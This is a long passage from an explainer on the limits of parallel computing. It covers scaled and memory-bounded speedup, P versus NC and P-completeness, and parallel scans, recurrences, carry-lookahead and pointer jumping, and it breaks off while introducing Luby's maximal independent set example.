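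Even in Gustafson's situation, 1,024 times as much calculation doesn't produce 1,024 times as much detail. Denning notes that if an algorithm needs n² operations for a problem of size n, doubling the problem takes four times as many processors. In the Sandia wave program, the enlarged grid was 32 times as fine in each direction and therefore required shorter time steps. The team kept the number of steps the same, so the large run covered only a thirty-second of the physical time that the small one did.

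The program would need 32 times as many steps to follow the wave for the same period. These must run one after another, so the run would take nearly five days instead of three and a half hours. If the running time has to stay the same, 1,024 processors allow a grid only about ten times as fine, because ten times as many points in each of two directions and ten times as many steps make a thousand times the work. That is still a large gain, but less than a user would expect from the figure of 1,020 alone.

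Climate scientists face the same problem today. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) compares a model with grid cells 10 km wide, run on 384 processing units, with one whose cells are 1.25 km wide, run on 24,576. The finer model has 64 times as many cells on 64 times as many units, and the researchers estimate that it runs at about 90% of the coarser one's speed, or 150 simulated days per day against 167. But they ran the coarse model with the fine model's short time steps. With longer steps, the coarse model would have needed fewer of them, and the fine model's relative speed would have been lower. The 90% figure fairly measures how well the machine handles more cells, but it leaves out the extra time steps that smaller cells require.

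Fixed-size speedup can also be high if each processor still has plenty of work. In *Kilometer-Scale E3SM Land Model Simulation over North America* (2025), the same simulation ran about seven times as fast on eight times as many cores (50,400 instead of 6,300), an efficiency of 87%. Each core still had more than 400 grid cells to process, down from about 3,500. The start-up stage was closer to what Amdahl would have expected, taking around 1,600 seconds on anything from 12,500 to 25,200 cores. That delay is a much larger share of the total run time when simulating a few days than when simulating a century.

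#### The limit set by memory

Memory often decides how far a problem can grow. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, let the problem grow until it fills the memory of all N processors. If the parallel work becomes G times as large, and f is the serial fraction of the original job, the speedup is

S = (f + (1 − f)G) / (f + (1 − f)G/N)

Setting G = 1 gives Amdahl's formula, and G = N gives Gustafson's. For multiplying square matrices (tables of numbers), G can be larger than N. A hundred processors have enough memory for matrices ten times as wide, which take a thousand times as many operations. With f = 1%, the speedup is 99.9, compared with 99 from Gustafson's formula, but the run takes almost ten times as long as the original. If every processor has to keep its own copy of one matrix, G can't exceed about 5.2, however many processors there are. *Supercomputers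 as a Continous Medium* (2024) also uses matrix multiplication to argue that there is no single correct way to scale a problem.

### Does a larger problem change the subject?

Gustafson ended his article by saying that speedup *should* be measured by scaling the problem. An obvious objection is that a result for a larger problem does not refute Amdahl's limit for the original one. Scaling can also hide a poor program. In *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results*, a satirical list of tricks, Bailey (1991) advises scientists whose graphs trail off to scale up the problem with the number of processors and "omit any mention of this fact". Hager, who continues the joke on his blog, adds that counting only the operations in the parallel part makes the efficiency of a scaled run appear perfect. In the weather example, this would raise the speedup from 1,014 to 1,024 and hide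 the serial part.

The Sandia team didn't use this trick, since they published both figures for every program. They defended the scaled figure on the grounds that it describes what users do. Gustafson wrote that only academic researchers take a fixed problem and run it on different numbers of processors, while everyone else uses a faster machine to run a larger problem in about the same time. Similarly, according to the supercomputing conference SC16 (2015), Horst Simon, a specialist in the field, said that people originally built parallel computers for problems that needed more than one processor, not to speed up problems that one could handle. Juurlink and Meenderinck (2012), in *Amdahl's Law for Predicting the Future of Multicores Considered Harmful*, similarly criticise forecasts for chips with many cores for often assuming that the problem will never grow.

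This is a good reason to buy a parallel machine, and a good reply to anyone who used Amdahl's law to argue that such machines would be useless. It doesn't justify Gustafson's "should", because some users can't substitute a larger problem for the one they have. Bell and colleagues describe Anton 2, a computer built to simulate the motion of molecules. One of its standard tests is a protein in water with 23,558 atoms in total, which is less than one atom per core on a machine with 33,792 processor cores. A biologist who wants to watch this protein for longer gains nothing from simulating a bigger one. The time steps still have to run one after another, and each step has little work left to divide among more cores.

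## Serial algorithms and problems that may have no parallel algorithm

Molecular simulations run their time steps one after another, but the problem itself may not be serial, since another algorithm might reach the final state in far fewer steps. Every method of adding n numbers needs at least log₂ n steps, but this limit is so low that it rules out very little. Some problems seem to require a long chain of steps, but nobody has proved that every method needs one. Greenlaw and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they knew of "no provably inherently sequential problem".

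Theorists can prove a weaker result, that a fast parallel algorithm for any one of a large group of problems would give fast parallel algorithms for all the others. The exact statement uses two classes of problems, P and NC.

### P and NC

P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Sorting is in P, because even comparing every item with every other takes only about n² steps. Trying every possible selection from n items takes 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial. Each extra item doubles the time, so the method is impractical for even 100 items.

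NC is the class of problems that can be solved in polylogarithmic time, meaning a fixed power of log n, with a number of processors polynomial in n. For a million inputs, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400. Stephen Cook named the class "Nick's Class" after Nick Pippenger, who had studied such problems. Adding n numbers is in NC because they can be added in pairs, and sorting is in NC because it can be done fast enough with n² processors.

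By the work law, a problem that takes n² operations needs nearly n² processors to finish in polylogarithmic time, so the theory lets the number of processors grow with the input, even though any real machine has a fixed number. Greenlaw and colleagues compare this with the study of memory, where it is useful to know how quickly an algorithm's needs grow even though every real computer has a fixed amount.

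Every problem in NC is also in P. As Burch explains, one processor can do the work of all the processors in turn, and the total time, a polynomial number of processors multiplied by a polylogarithmic time, is still polynomial. No one knows whether P contains any problems outside NC. Greenlaw and colleagues define an inherently sequential problem as one that is in P but not in NC.

A third class, randomised NC, allows algorithms to use random numbers and to be wrong with a probability of at most 1/4. Running many copies of such an algorithm at once can make the chance of error as small as needed. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) describes a problem in this class that amounts to checking whether every worker in a group can be given a different job.

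Suppose two workers can each do either of two jobs. A table with a row for each worker and a column for each job has a 1 in all four places. The algorithm calculates the table's determinant, which for a two-by-two table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. Each product stands for one way of assigning the jobs. Both ways are possible here, but the products cancel, since 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The algorithm therefore replaces each 1 with a random number from 1 to 400 before it calculates the determinant. Whatever three of the numbers are, at most one value of the fourth makes the products equal, so the chance of missing a valid assignment is at most 1 in 400. Determinants are in NC, so the test is also fast for large tables.

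In 2026 Abhranil Chatterjee and four colleagues found an algorithm that solves this problem without random numbers, which puts the problem in NC itself. Researchers had been seeking such an algorithm for decades.

### Reductions and the circuit value problem

A reduction is a way of solving one problem using any method that solves another. Greenlaw and colleagues give examples based on maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network of pipes from one point to another. If the answer is a whole number below 16, it can be written with four binary digits, and running four copies of a fast method for finding any single digit gives all four at once.

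Now suppose the method can only tell whether the flow is less than a given number. The natural plan is to ask about 8, then about 4 or 12 depending on the answer, and so on. This also takes four questions, but each must wait for the answer to the one before. Asking about every possible number at once avoids the wait, but takes about 2ᵐ questions for an answer with m binary digits.

A reduction can thus be serial even if it makes few calls to a very fast method. To compare how well problems parallelise, theorists require the reduction itself to run in polylogarithmic time on a polynomial number of processors. Without this condition, the reduction could solve the whole problem serially without calling the method.

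A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P reduces to it in this way. Cook found the first such problem in 1973. In 1975, Richard Ladner showed that the circuit value problem is P-complete, and it is now the usual starting point for proving that other problems are. Given a circuit of logic gates and a 0 or 1 for each of its inputs, the task is to compute the output. For example, if the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, an AND gate on the first two gives 0, and an OR gate on that result and the third input gives 1.

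One processor can evaluate the gates in order, so the problem is in P. With enough processors, the time is the span, which here is the length of the longest path through the circuit. A circuit with a million gates might be only 20 gates deep, or it might contain a path of half a million gates. Nobody knows a general way to shorten such long paths.

Ladner's proof turns the run of any polynomial-time program into a circuit. It describes the program as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. If the machine stops within t steps, its head can visit at most t + 1 cells, so the whole run fits in a grid with a row for each step and a column for each cell. Each square records the symbol in that cell at that step, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state.

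Since the head moves at most one cell per step, each square depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours in the row before. A small circuit can work out the new square from these three, and the same circuit works everywhere in the grid. About a million copies of it, wired together row by row, reproduce a run of 1,000 steps. The program's input goes in at the first row, and its answer comes out at the last. Many processors can build the whole circuit quickly, because the copies are all alike and each processor can wire up its own.

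Suppose someone finds an NC algorithm for the circuit value problem. Any problem in P with a running time of nᵏ has a circuit of about n²ᵏ gates, and the new algorithm evaluates that circuit in a time that is a fixed power of log(n²ᵏ). Since log(n²ᵏ) is 2k log n, the time is also polylogarithmic in n. Every problem in P would then be in NC.

Building the circuit does not save time, because the circuit has a row for each step of the original run, and evaluating it row by row takes at least as long as the run did. The hypothetical algorithm would have to evaluate the circuit of any program faster than this, without any information about the program's purpose.

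To show that another problem is P-complete, it is enough to reduce the circuit value problem to it. Greenlaw and colleagues list about 140 P-complete problems, including maximum flow and linear programming (finding the best quantities under linear constraints). Predicting the behavior of some cellular automata (grids of cells that update by a local rule) is also P-complete.

### The evidence that P and NC differ

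A P-complete problem is inherently sequential if P and NC differ, but nobody has proved that they do. In a July 2026 comment on Limaye and Husfeldt's post, the complexity theorist Eric Allender still described finding out which of the main complexity classes are distinct as an important task. Theorists know that NC lacks some problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but these may all lie outside P. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, even NC = NP remains possible, though it would be far more surprising than P = NC.

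*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning needs more serial computation for some tasks. It says that complexity theory "proves" that some problems do not parallelise efficiently, but it cites Greenlaw and colleagues, who say that there is no such proof. The paper's formal argument is more careful and treats the claim as an assumption.

The assumption that P and NC differ is reasonable because several natural approaches to proving them equal cannot work. The many failed attempts to find NC algorithms for P-complete problems are weaker evidence. People also failed for decades to find an NC algorithm for matching workers to jobs, although that problem already had a fast randomised parallel algorithm and nobody had shown it to be P-complete.

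One such approach concerns memory. A single processor can carry out any NC algorithm with very little memory by recalculating values instead of storing them. So if P = NC, it could evaluate any circuit of n gates with memory polylogarithmic in n. The obvious way to try this is to store the outputs of a few gates, discard them when space runs out, and recalculate them when necessary.

Theorists study this method as a game in which a pebble on a gate represents a stored value. A player can put a pebble on a gate only if all the gates that feed it have pebbles. For some circuits, every strategy needs at least about n/log n pebbles, which is far more than any power of log n for large n. Essentially all known algorithms for the circuit value problem follow the rules of this game or a variant of it, so a proof that P = NC would need a very different kind of algorithm.

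Another approach is to start the second half of a computation before the first half has finished. If a program has only three internal states, processors can compute the second half from each state and keep the correct result once the first half ends. Splitting each half repeatedly in the same way reduces a run of a million steps to about 20 rounds. This also works for programs whose memory is proportional to log n, since the number of possible states is then polynomial in n. But a program with 300 bits of memory can have 2³⁰⁰ states at the midpoint, which is too many to try, and most programs use much more memory.

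### Shortening any computation with unlimited hardware

In 1985 Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved that if a Turing machine can do a computation in T steps, a parallel machine with unlimited processors can do it in O(√T) steps, even when the number of possible states is huge. Their parallel machine is idealised, in that every processor can read any part of a shared memory in one step.

The method makes an enormous table in advance. In √T steps, the Turing machine's head can move at most √T cells, so what happens during that time depends only on the machine's state and the contents of the nearby tape. Each processor takes one possible combination of state and contents and works out the next √T steps. All the processors do this at once, which takes about √T steps. They can then follow the actual run by looking up √T entries in the table, each of which covers √T steps.

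For a run of 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, both stages take about 100 steps. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to fill 100 cells with 0s and 1s, and the table needs entries for all of them. Greenlaw and colleagues report that the number of processors grows faster than 2 to the power √T. A run of a million steps would therefore need more than 10³⁰⁰ processors for a speedup of about 1,000.

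Dymond and Tompa also considered circuits in which each gate has at most two inputs. These can reproduce a run of T steps in depth O(T/log T), but they again need exponentially many gates, at least 2 to a power proportional to T/log T. For a million steps, the depth is about 50,000, a speedup of only 20.

The speedup in the √T result may come partly from memory, because the parallel machine's shared memory is more flexible than the serial machine's tape. Mak (1993), in *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?*, gives both machines the same kind of memory. The parallel machine is still faster for several types of memory, including a version of the memory in ordinary computers, though the gain is at most about a factor of log T. Mak concludes that parallelism alone is enough to speed up any serial computation.

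So a serial computation can sometimes be done in fewer steps. But the definition of an inherently sequential problem allows only a polynomial number of processors. With that many, the general methods speed up a computation by at most a constant factor, and Greenlaw and colleagues knew of no better ones.

### What P-completeness leaves open

If P and NC differ, a P-complete problem has no polylogarithmic-time algorithm with a polynomial number of processors. Very large speedups are still possible. Greenlaw and colleagues describe a P-complete version of the circuit value problem in which the circuit is square, with as many gates in each level as there are levels. A square circuit with a million gates has 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates, so 1,000 processors can evaluate it in 1,000 steps, a speedup of 1,000. With 100 million gates, 10,000 processors give a speedup of 10,000.

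Anne Condon showed that this is probably close to the limit for square circuits. If anyone could reduce the time from about √n to a smaller power of n, every problem in P would have a parallel algorithm with a speedup that grows as some power of n. The limit may be higher for other P-complete problems. Burch suggests that maximum flow might have an algorithm that takes m²n/N + √N steps on N processors for a network with n junctions and m pipes. If m²n is a billion, such an algorithm would run almost 10,000 times as fast on 10,000 processors as on one, without any breakthrough on P versus NC.

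But an algorithm in NC may be useless in practice. For 100 workers and 100 jobs, the randomised matching test uses a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. In the version without random numbers that Limaye and Husfeldt describe, the table grows to about ten billion rows and ten billion columns, though most entries are zero. Allender considers the result a major advance, but says that an NC algorithm does not imply faster parallel computing in practice.

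Even with enough processors, a polylogarithmic time can be long. For example, (log₂ n)⁴ is less than √n only when n exceeds about 13 trillion. Greenlaw and colleagues therefore suggest that practical polylogarithmic-time algorithms should take at most (log n)² steps and use at most about n² processors.

P-completeness also concerns the hardest inputs of each size, and a user may never meet them. Someone whose circuits are all 20 gates deep can evaluate them quickly in parallel. Maximum flow is in randomised NC if every pipe has a capacity of 0 or 1. Because P-completeness concerns only the hardest inputs, it is not enough for a cryptographic puzzle that has to be slow to solve every time.

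An approximate answer is sometimes easier to compute in parallel than an exact one. One example is the problem of finding the largest number d for which a social network contains a group whose members each have at least d friends within the group. For any fraction below one half, there is an NC algorithm that guarantees an answer of at least that fraction of the true d. An NC algorithm that guaranteed half or more would imply that P = NC.

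#### Replacing a P-complete procedure

Some P-completeness results concern a particular procedure more than the task people use it for. Suppose a company wants to pack items into as few boxes as possible. A common method is to take the items from largest to smallest and put each into the first box with enough room. If the minimum is 90 boxes, this method uses at most about 110. Working out which box the method puts each item in is P-complete, because each placement depends on the earlier ones.

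But the company doesn't need that exact packing. Richard Anderson, Ernst Mayr and Manfred Warmuth found an NC algorithm that packs the items differently with the same guarantee. Greedy selection, elimination with pivoting and ordered graph search are also P-complete and have faster parallel substitutes.

Two algorithms can give the same output but differ in how well they parallelise. Greenlaw and colleagues therefore call an algorithm inherently sequential if predicting all its intermediate values is P-complete. An algorithm can meet this definition even if a different algorithm easily computes the same final answer in parallel. Greenlaw and colleagues think compilers are unlikely to find such parallel algorithms automatically, because they often have little in common with the serial one.

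### The serial fraction and P-completeness

Amdahl's f describes one program on one size of input, while P-completeness describes a problem as its inputs grow. A loop that adds numbers in order has f = 1 at every size, although addition is in NC. Evaluating square circuits is P-complete, but the equivalent f falls as the circuits grow. Evaluating a million-gate circuit level by level gives a speedup of at most 1,000, the same limit as for a program with f = 0.1%. For 100 million gates, the equivalent f is 0.01%.

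P-completeness applies to every algorithm for the problem, but unlike f it gives no numerical limit on the speedup. For example, even if P and NC are different, a P-complete problem could have a parallel algorithm that runs in time n^0.2, which is not polylogarithmic. Yet for an input of size ten billion, n^0.2 is 100, while (log₂ n)² is about 1,100.

Liu and colleagues cite Amdahl's law as showing that seriality is "a hard upper bound on speedups achievable by parallelism". This is true for a program with a known f and a fixed input. But an inherently sequential problem need not have a fixed maximum speedup, since the speedup for square circuits grows without limit.

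A high f is a reason to look for another algorithm. If the problem is P-complete, a polylogarithmic algorithm is probably not worth looking for, but changing the problem may help. Greenlaw and colleagues advise designers to avoid building a larger algorithm around linear programming or maximum flow, and to see whether they can express the same task as a matching problem instead.

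## Running totals and linear recurrences

Running totals can be computed in parallel, although the familiar method is serial. On a bank statement, for example, a clerk works out each balance from the one before it. Hillis and Steele (1986), in *Data Parallel Algorithms*, give parallel algorithms for running totals, for splitting text into words and for finding the end of a linked list, while conceding that each might seem "an inherently serial process". Stone (1971), in *An Efficient Parallel Algorithm for the Solution of a Tridiagonal Linear System*, gives one for a common type of equation, for which the usual methods "appear to be inherently serial". Westrick (2025), in *Lecture 3 Notes*, also gives a parallel algorithm, and still introduces running totals as a tool for computations that "may at first appear to be sequential".

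Adding numbers in pairs gives the final total in a few rounds but skips most of the running totals. Each running total could be calculated separately, with its own tree of additions. For 1,024 numbers, this takes only ten rounds but 523,776 additions, compared with 1,023 for a loop. A scan, the parallel method for computing all the running totals of a list, avoids most of these extra additions by sharing subtotals.

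### Scanning eight numbers

Hillis and Steele give each number its own processor. In the first round, every processor adds its left neighbor's value to its own. In the second round it adds the value two places to its left, and in the third, the value four places to its left. A processor with nothing that far to its left keeps its current value. For the list 3, 1, 7, 0, 4, 1, 6, 3, the rounds go as follows.

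| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 22 | 25 |

The last entry starts as 3, becomes 6 + 3 = 9, then 4 + 1 + 6 + 3 = 14, and finally the sum of all eight numbers. Each round doubles the number of items an entry can cover, so three rounds are enough for eight items and ten for 1,024. The method makes 17 additions for the eight numbers, while a loop makes seven.

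The other well-known method, which programmers associate with the computer scientist Guy Blelloch, makes fewer additions but takes more rounds. It passes over a tree of subtotals twice. In the version in MIT's *Parallel Prefix* (2004), the processors first add pairwise as usual but keep every subtotal: 4, 7, 5, 9, then 11, 14, then 25. The second pass works back towards the original list. The running totals of the four pairs are 4, 11, 16 and 25, which are also every second running total of the full list. Only the 16 needs a new addition (11 + 5). Three more additions fill the gaps: 4 + 7 = 11, 11 + 4 = 15 and 16 + 6 = 22. The whole scan takes 11 additions in five rounds.

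A third method needs the minimum number of rounds without so many additions. Ladner and Fischer, in *Parallel Prefix Computation*, published it in 1980.

| Method | Rounds, 8 numbers | Additions, 8 numbers | Rounds, 1,024 numbers | Additions, 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 7 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Hillis and Steele | 3 | 17 | 10 | 9,217 |
| Two-pass tree | 5 | 11 | 19 | 2,036 |
| Ladner and Fischer | 3 | 12 | 10 | 3,487 |

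Ladner and Fischer proved that their method, which takes log₂ n rounds, always needs fewer than 4n additions. This contradicts Merrill and Garland's statement in *Single-pass Parallel Prefix Scan with Decoupled Look-back* that no known method has both log₂ n rounds and O(n) work. The drawback of Ladner and Fischer's method is that a single subtotal may have to go to many places at once, up to 512 for a list of 1,024, which is awkward to build in hardware.

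A parallel scan must do more additions than a loop. Merrill and Garland cite Snir's proof that the rounds and additions needed to scan n numbers total at least 2n − 2. A method that scans 1,024 numbers in ten rounds therefore needs at least 2,036 additions, about twice as many as a loop.

### Operations that can be regrouped

These methods require only that addition is associative, meaning that regrouping the terms does not change the result. They therefore also work for any other associative operation, such as multiplication or finding the largest value so far. The methods keep the items in order, so they work even if swapping two items would change the result. Joining pieces of text is associative, for example, even though swapping "house" and "boat" turns "houseboat" into "boathouse".

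Subtraction is not associative, since (10 − 4) − 3 is 3 and 10 − (4 − 3) is 9. But a bank can still compute running balances from a list of withdrawals with a parallel scan if it treats each withdrawal as the addition of a negative number, because addition is associative. Choosing a different operation in this way is often the main step in finding a parallel algorithm.

Westrick gives an example without arithmetic, in which a spreadsheet shows the date only on the first row of each day and the blanks need filling in. A scan can do this in parallel, although copying each date down from the row above looks serial. The scan uses an operation that takes two neighbouring entries and keeps the later one unless it is blank. Because this operation is associative, the scan can fill a column of 1,024 rows in ten rounds.

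Computer arithmetic is only approximately associative because of rounding. Fraser, Xu and Leiserson found that existing parallel scans of numbers with fractional parts were either fast or accurate, but not both. They designed two that are much more accurate than a leading fast scan and run at a similar speed.

### Combining the steps of a recurrence

In a recurrence, each value depends on the value before it. Next month's debt on a loan, for instance, is this month's debt times 1.01, minus the payment. The recurrence is linear if every step has the form

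xₜ = aₜxₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where the a's and b's are known in advance. Running totals are the case in which every a is 1.

The operation in this loop multiplies by one number and adds another, and regrouping it directly does not work. The solution is to combine the steps before knowing the values they apply to. The first two steps are x₁ = a₁x₀ + b₁ and x₂ = a₂x₁ + b₂. Substituting the first into the second gives

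x₂ = a₂(a₁x₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₁a₂)x₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

This has the same form as a single step. If the pair (a, b) stands for "multiply by a, then add b", the rule is

(a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) = (a₁a₂, a₂b₁ + b₂)

Combining pairs is associative because both ways of grouping three steps apply them in the same order, so a scan can combine the pairs.

Suppose a recurrence starts from x₀ = 10 and has four steps: double and add 1, triple and add 2, subtract 5, double and add 4. Written as pairs of multiplier and addend, the steps are (2, 1), (3, 2), (1, −5) and (2, 4). In the first round, one processor combines the first two steps into (6, 5) while another combines the last two into (2, −6). In the second round, one processor combines these results into (12, 4), which covers all four steps, while another combines (6, 5) with the third step to get (6, 0). Four processors can then apply (2, 1),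 (6, 5), (6, 0) and (12, 4) to 10 at the same time.

| Step | Its own pair | All steps so far | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (6, 5) | 6 × 10 + 5 = 65 |
| 3 | (1, −5) | (6, 0) | 6 × 10 + 0 = 60 |
| 4 | (2, 4) | (12, 4) | 12 × 10 + 4 = 124 |

The pair (2, −6) gives the outcome of the last two steps for any value at the midpoint, so processors don't need to try every possible value. They can try them all for a program with few internal states, but not here, because the value could be any number.

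The method takes about eight arithmetic operations per item, while the loop takes two. Combining two pairs takes two multiplications and an addition, and a two-pass scan does this about twice per item. Applying the result takes two more operations.

#### Stone's equations

Stone wanted to solve systems of equations in which each unknown is linked only to its two neighbours, like the temperatures at points along a metal rod. The standard method goes down the list of equations and then back up. Both sweeps are linear recurrences, but they need coefficients from a third recurrence, which divides by the previous value:

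uᵢ = dᵢ − cᵢ/uᵢ₋₁

This formula is not linear. Stone made it linear by writing each u as a ratio, uᵢ = qᵢ/qᵢ₋₁, which turns the formula into qᵢ = dᵢqᵢ₋₁ − cᵢqᵢ₋₂. If every d is 2 and every c is 1, for example, the u's are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4, and the q's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each q depends on the two before it, so describing a step now takes a two-by-two matrix instead of a pair (a, b). Matrix multiplication is also associative.

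Stone designed the method for the Illiac IV, the machine IBM had asked Amdahl to assess. By Stone's counts, solving 256 equations takes about 2,300 operations on one processor and roughly 140 rounds on 256 processors, a speedup of about 16. That is a large gain for a method that looked serial, but only a sixteenth of the ideal speedup, because most of the machine's work is extra operations.

Kogge and Stone (1972), in *A Parallel Algorithm for the Efficient Solution of a General Class*, extended the approach to other pairs of operations that follow similar rules. One such pair, adding and taking the larger of two numbers, can be used to calculate when customers leave a queue. At a shop with one counter, each customer's service starts when they arrive or when the previous customer leaves, whichever is later. If four customers arrive at minutes 0, 1, 6 and 7 and need 3, 2, 1 and 4 minutes of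 service, they leave at minutes 3, 5, 7 and 11.

The first two customers can be combined into one, who is done at minute 5 or five minutes after the counter becomes free, whichever is later. The last two can be combined into one who is done at minute 11 or five minutes after the counter becomes free, again whichever is later. A scan can combine thousands of customers this way, even though the shop has to serve them one at a time.

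The approach depends on the formula for the combined steps staying short. If each step squares the previous value and adds a constant, that formula grows with every step, and combining steps in advance saves no time.

### Carries and text

Long addition also looks serial because each column must wait for a carry, and the MIT notes call carrying, as schools teach it, "inherently serial". To reduce this delay, Charles Babbage devised a mechanism to anticipate carries in his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed in the nineteenth century but never built. Electronic computers do something similar with circuits called carry-lookahead adders.

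Each column is one of three types. If its digits add up to 10 or more, it produces a carry whatever happens to its right. If they add up to 8 or less, it never produces one. If they add up to 9, it produces a carry only when it receives one. All the columns can be sorted into these types at the same time.

In 4,726 + 3,275, the units add up to 11 and produce a carry. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9 and pass it on, and the thousands add up to 7 and stop it. Two neighbouring blocks of columns combine by a rule: if the left block passes carries on, the combined block behaves like the right one, and otherwise it behaves like the left one. So the units and tens together produce a carry, while the hundreds and thousands together stop one. Because the rule is associative, a scan can find every carry. Adding each carry to its column then gives 8,001.

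Ladner and Fischer remarked that efficient parallel solutions to such problems seemed "complicated and mysterious" and dependent on the details of each problem. They showed that carry-lookahead addition is an ordinary scan, and used their general method to build binary adders. One of these, for 64-bit numbers, has 632 logic gates and a longest path of 14 gates. By the same formulas, a circuit that computes the carries in order would have about 317 gates and a longest path of 128. The parallel adder therefore uses about twice as many gates and is about nine times as fast.

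The method works for any machine with a fixed number of internal states. Hillis and Steele use it to split the text of a computer program into words and symbols. A space normally separates two words, but not inside a quotation, so its meaning depends on all the quotation marks before it. A simplified version has two states, inside and outside a quotation. Ordinary characters do not change the state, and a quotation mark reverses it. Any stretch of text therefore either keeps the state or reverses it, and a processor can find out which without knowing what came before.

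Hillis and Steele's full example has nine states, so each stretch of text needs a table with nine entries, one for each possible starting state. Combining two tables takes nine look-ups, while a serial program needs only one per character. They therefore expect the parallel method to be faster only for sufficiently long texts.

### Finding the end of a linked list

A linked list is a set of items scattered through memory, each holding the address of the next. A program can find the ninth item only by following the eight addresses that lead to it. When Hillis and Steele began to program the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors, they assumed that linked lists would be useless on it, but they later wrote that "intuition was misleading".

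The solution, known as pointer jumping, gives every item its own processor. Each processor starts with the address of the next item. In every round, it replaces its address with the one currently stored at the item it points to, unless it has already reached the end. In a list of eight items, A to H, A points first to B, then to C, then to E, and after three rounds to H. The distances double because all the processors jump ahead at the same time. When A points to E, for example, E already points to H.

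The processors share the work of following every link. A list of a million items takes about 20 rounds. Total work rises, as in the Hillis–Steele scan, because a million processors are busy in most rounds. If each processor also passes along a subtotal, the same procedure computes running totals for the list.

Hillis and Steele describe a use in image processing, giving every connected region of one colour its own label. The obvious parallel method spreads a label from each pixel to its neighbours. If a region winds through the whole picture, this can take about as many steps as there are pixels. A method by their colleague Lim instead treats the boundary of each region as a linked list, and takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of pixels.

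### Scans on real machines

On a Connection Machine with 65,536 processors, adding up one number from each took about 200 microseconds. A single processor would have to complete an addition every three nanoseconds to match that time. Numbering a selected set of processors, which requires a scan, also took about 200 microseconds. Sorting 65,536 numbers took about 30 milliseconds, or about 150 times as long as a scan.

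Most lists have far more items than the computer has processors. The MIT notes describe 32,000 numbers on 32 processors. Each processor first computes running totals for its own block of 1,000. The processors then scan the 32 block totals, which takes about ten rounds. Finally, each processor adds the total of all earlier blocks to its own results. The whole computation takes about 2,010 steps instead of 31,999, for a speedup of 16. The speedup is half the number of processors because almost every number goes through two additions.

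On modern graphics processors, moving the data usually takes longer than adding it up. Merrill and Garland of Nvidia report that their scan runs almost as fast as the processor can copy the list.

An earlier design also divided the list into blocks, but it reintroduced a serial chain because each block had to wait for a total from the block before. Merrill and Garland calculate that on one Nvidia processor, with 256 numbers per block, the delay in passing on these totals would limit the scan to 490 million numbers a second, although the memory could handle 18 billion. In their own design, a block that would otherwise have to wait adds up the subtotals of several earlier blocks itself. This repeats some additions but removes most of the delay.

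### The effect on Amdahl's limit

Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on one processor, 90 of them on work that processors can share and 10 on a loop that computes running totals. The serial fraction f is 10%, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 10. Replacing the loop with a scan that makes twice as many additions increases the work to 110 seconds, but processors can share almost all of it. Ignoring communication, the speedups over the original 100 seconds are as follows.

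| Processors | Speedup with the loop | Speedup with the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 909 |

On one processor the scan is slower than the loop, and on two they take the same time. On 1,000 processors the job takes 0.11 seconds with the scan and 10.09 with the loop. The processors in the scan must still combine their 1,000 block totals in about 20 rounds, one after another. Even at a microsecond per round, that adds only 20 microseconds.

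Amdahl's law holds for both programs, but f is 10% for the one with the loop and close to zero for the one with the scan. The scan doesn't have to be especially efficient. If communication made it take 0.2 seconds instead of 0.02, the speedup would still be about 345. If the loop computed a linear recurrence and the parallel version needed four times as many operations, the speedup would be about 770.

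Timing the original program would not show whether a parallel algorithm for the running totals existed, because the Karp–Flatt estimate of f would be 10% either way.

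## Matching, linear algebra and graph search

A parallel scan gives the same running totals as the loop it replaces, but a P-complete procedure probably has no fast parallel algorithm that gives the same output on every input. The procedure may still be avoidable if its users will accept a different, equally valid answer, or if the task can be restated in algebra that processors can compute in parallel.

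### Any valid set instead of the first one

Suppose several committees want to meet at the same hour, and two committees conflict if they share a member. A maximal independent set is a conflict-free set of committees to which no other committee can be added without a conflict. It need not be the largest conflict-free set, which is much harder to find.

The greedy method goes down the list and admits each committee unless it conflicts with one already admitted. Stephen Cook showed in 1985 that predicting the result for a given order is P-complete. A committee is admitted exactly when no earlier committee that conflicts with it was admitted, just as a NOR gate outputs 1 exactly when all its inputs are 0. Any circuit can be built from NOR gates, so a suitable list of committees can imitate any circuit, and a fast way to predict the greedy choice would solve the circuit value problem.

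But the organiser may not care about the order of the list. In 1985 Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson published an NC algorithm that finds some maximal independent set, and in 1986 Michael Luby published a much simpler one. In each round of Luby's method, every remaining committee gets a random number. A committee joins the set if its number is lower than that of every remaining committee it conflicts with, and those committees then drop out.

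For example, suppose seven committees, A to G, each conflict only with their neighbours in the alphabet.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
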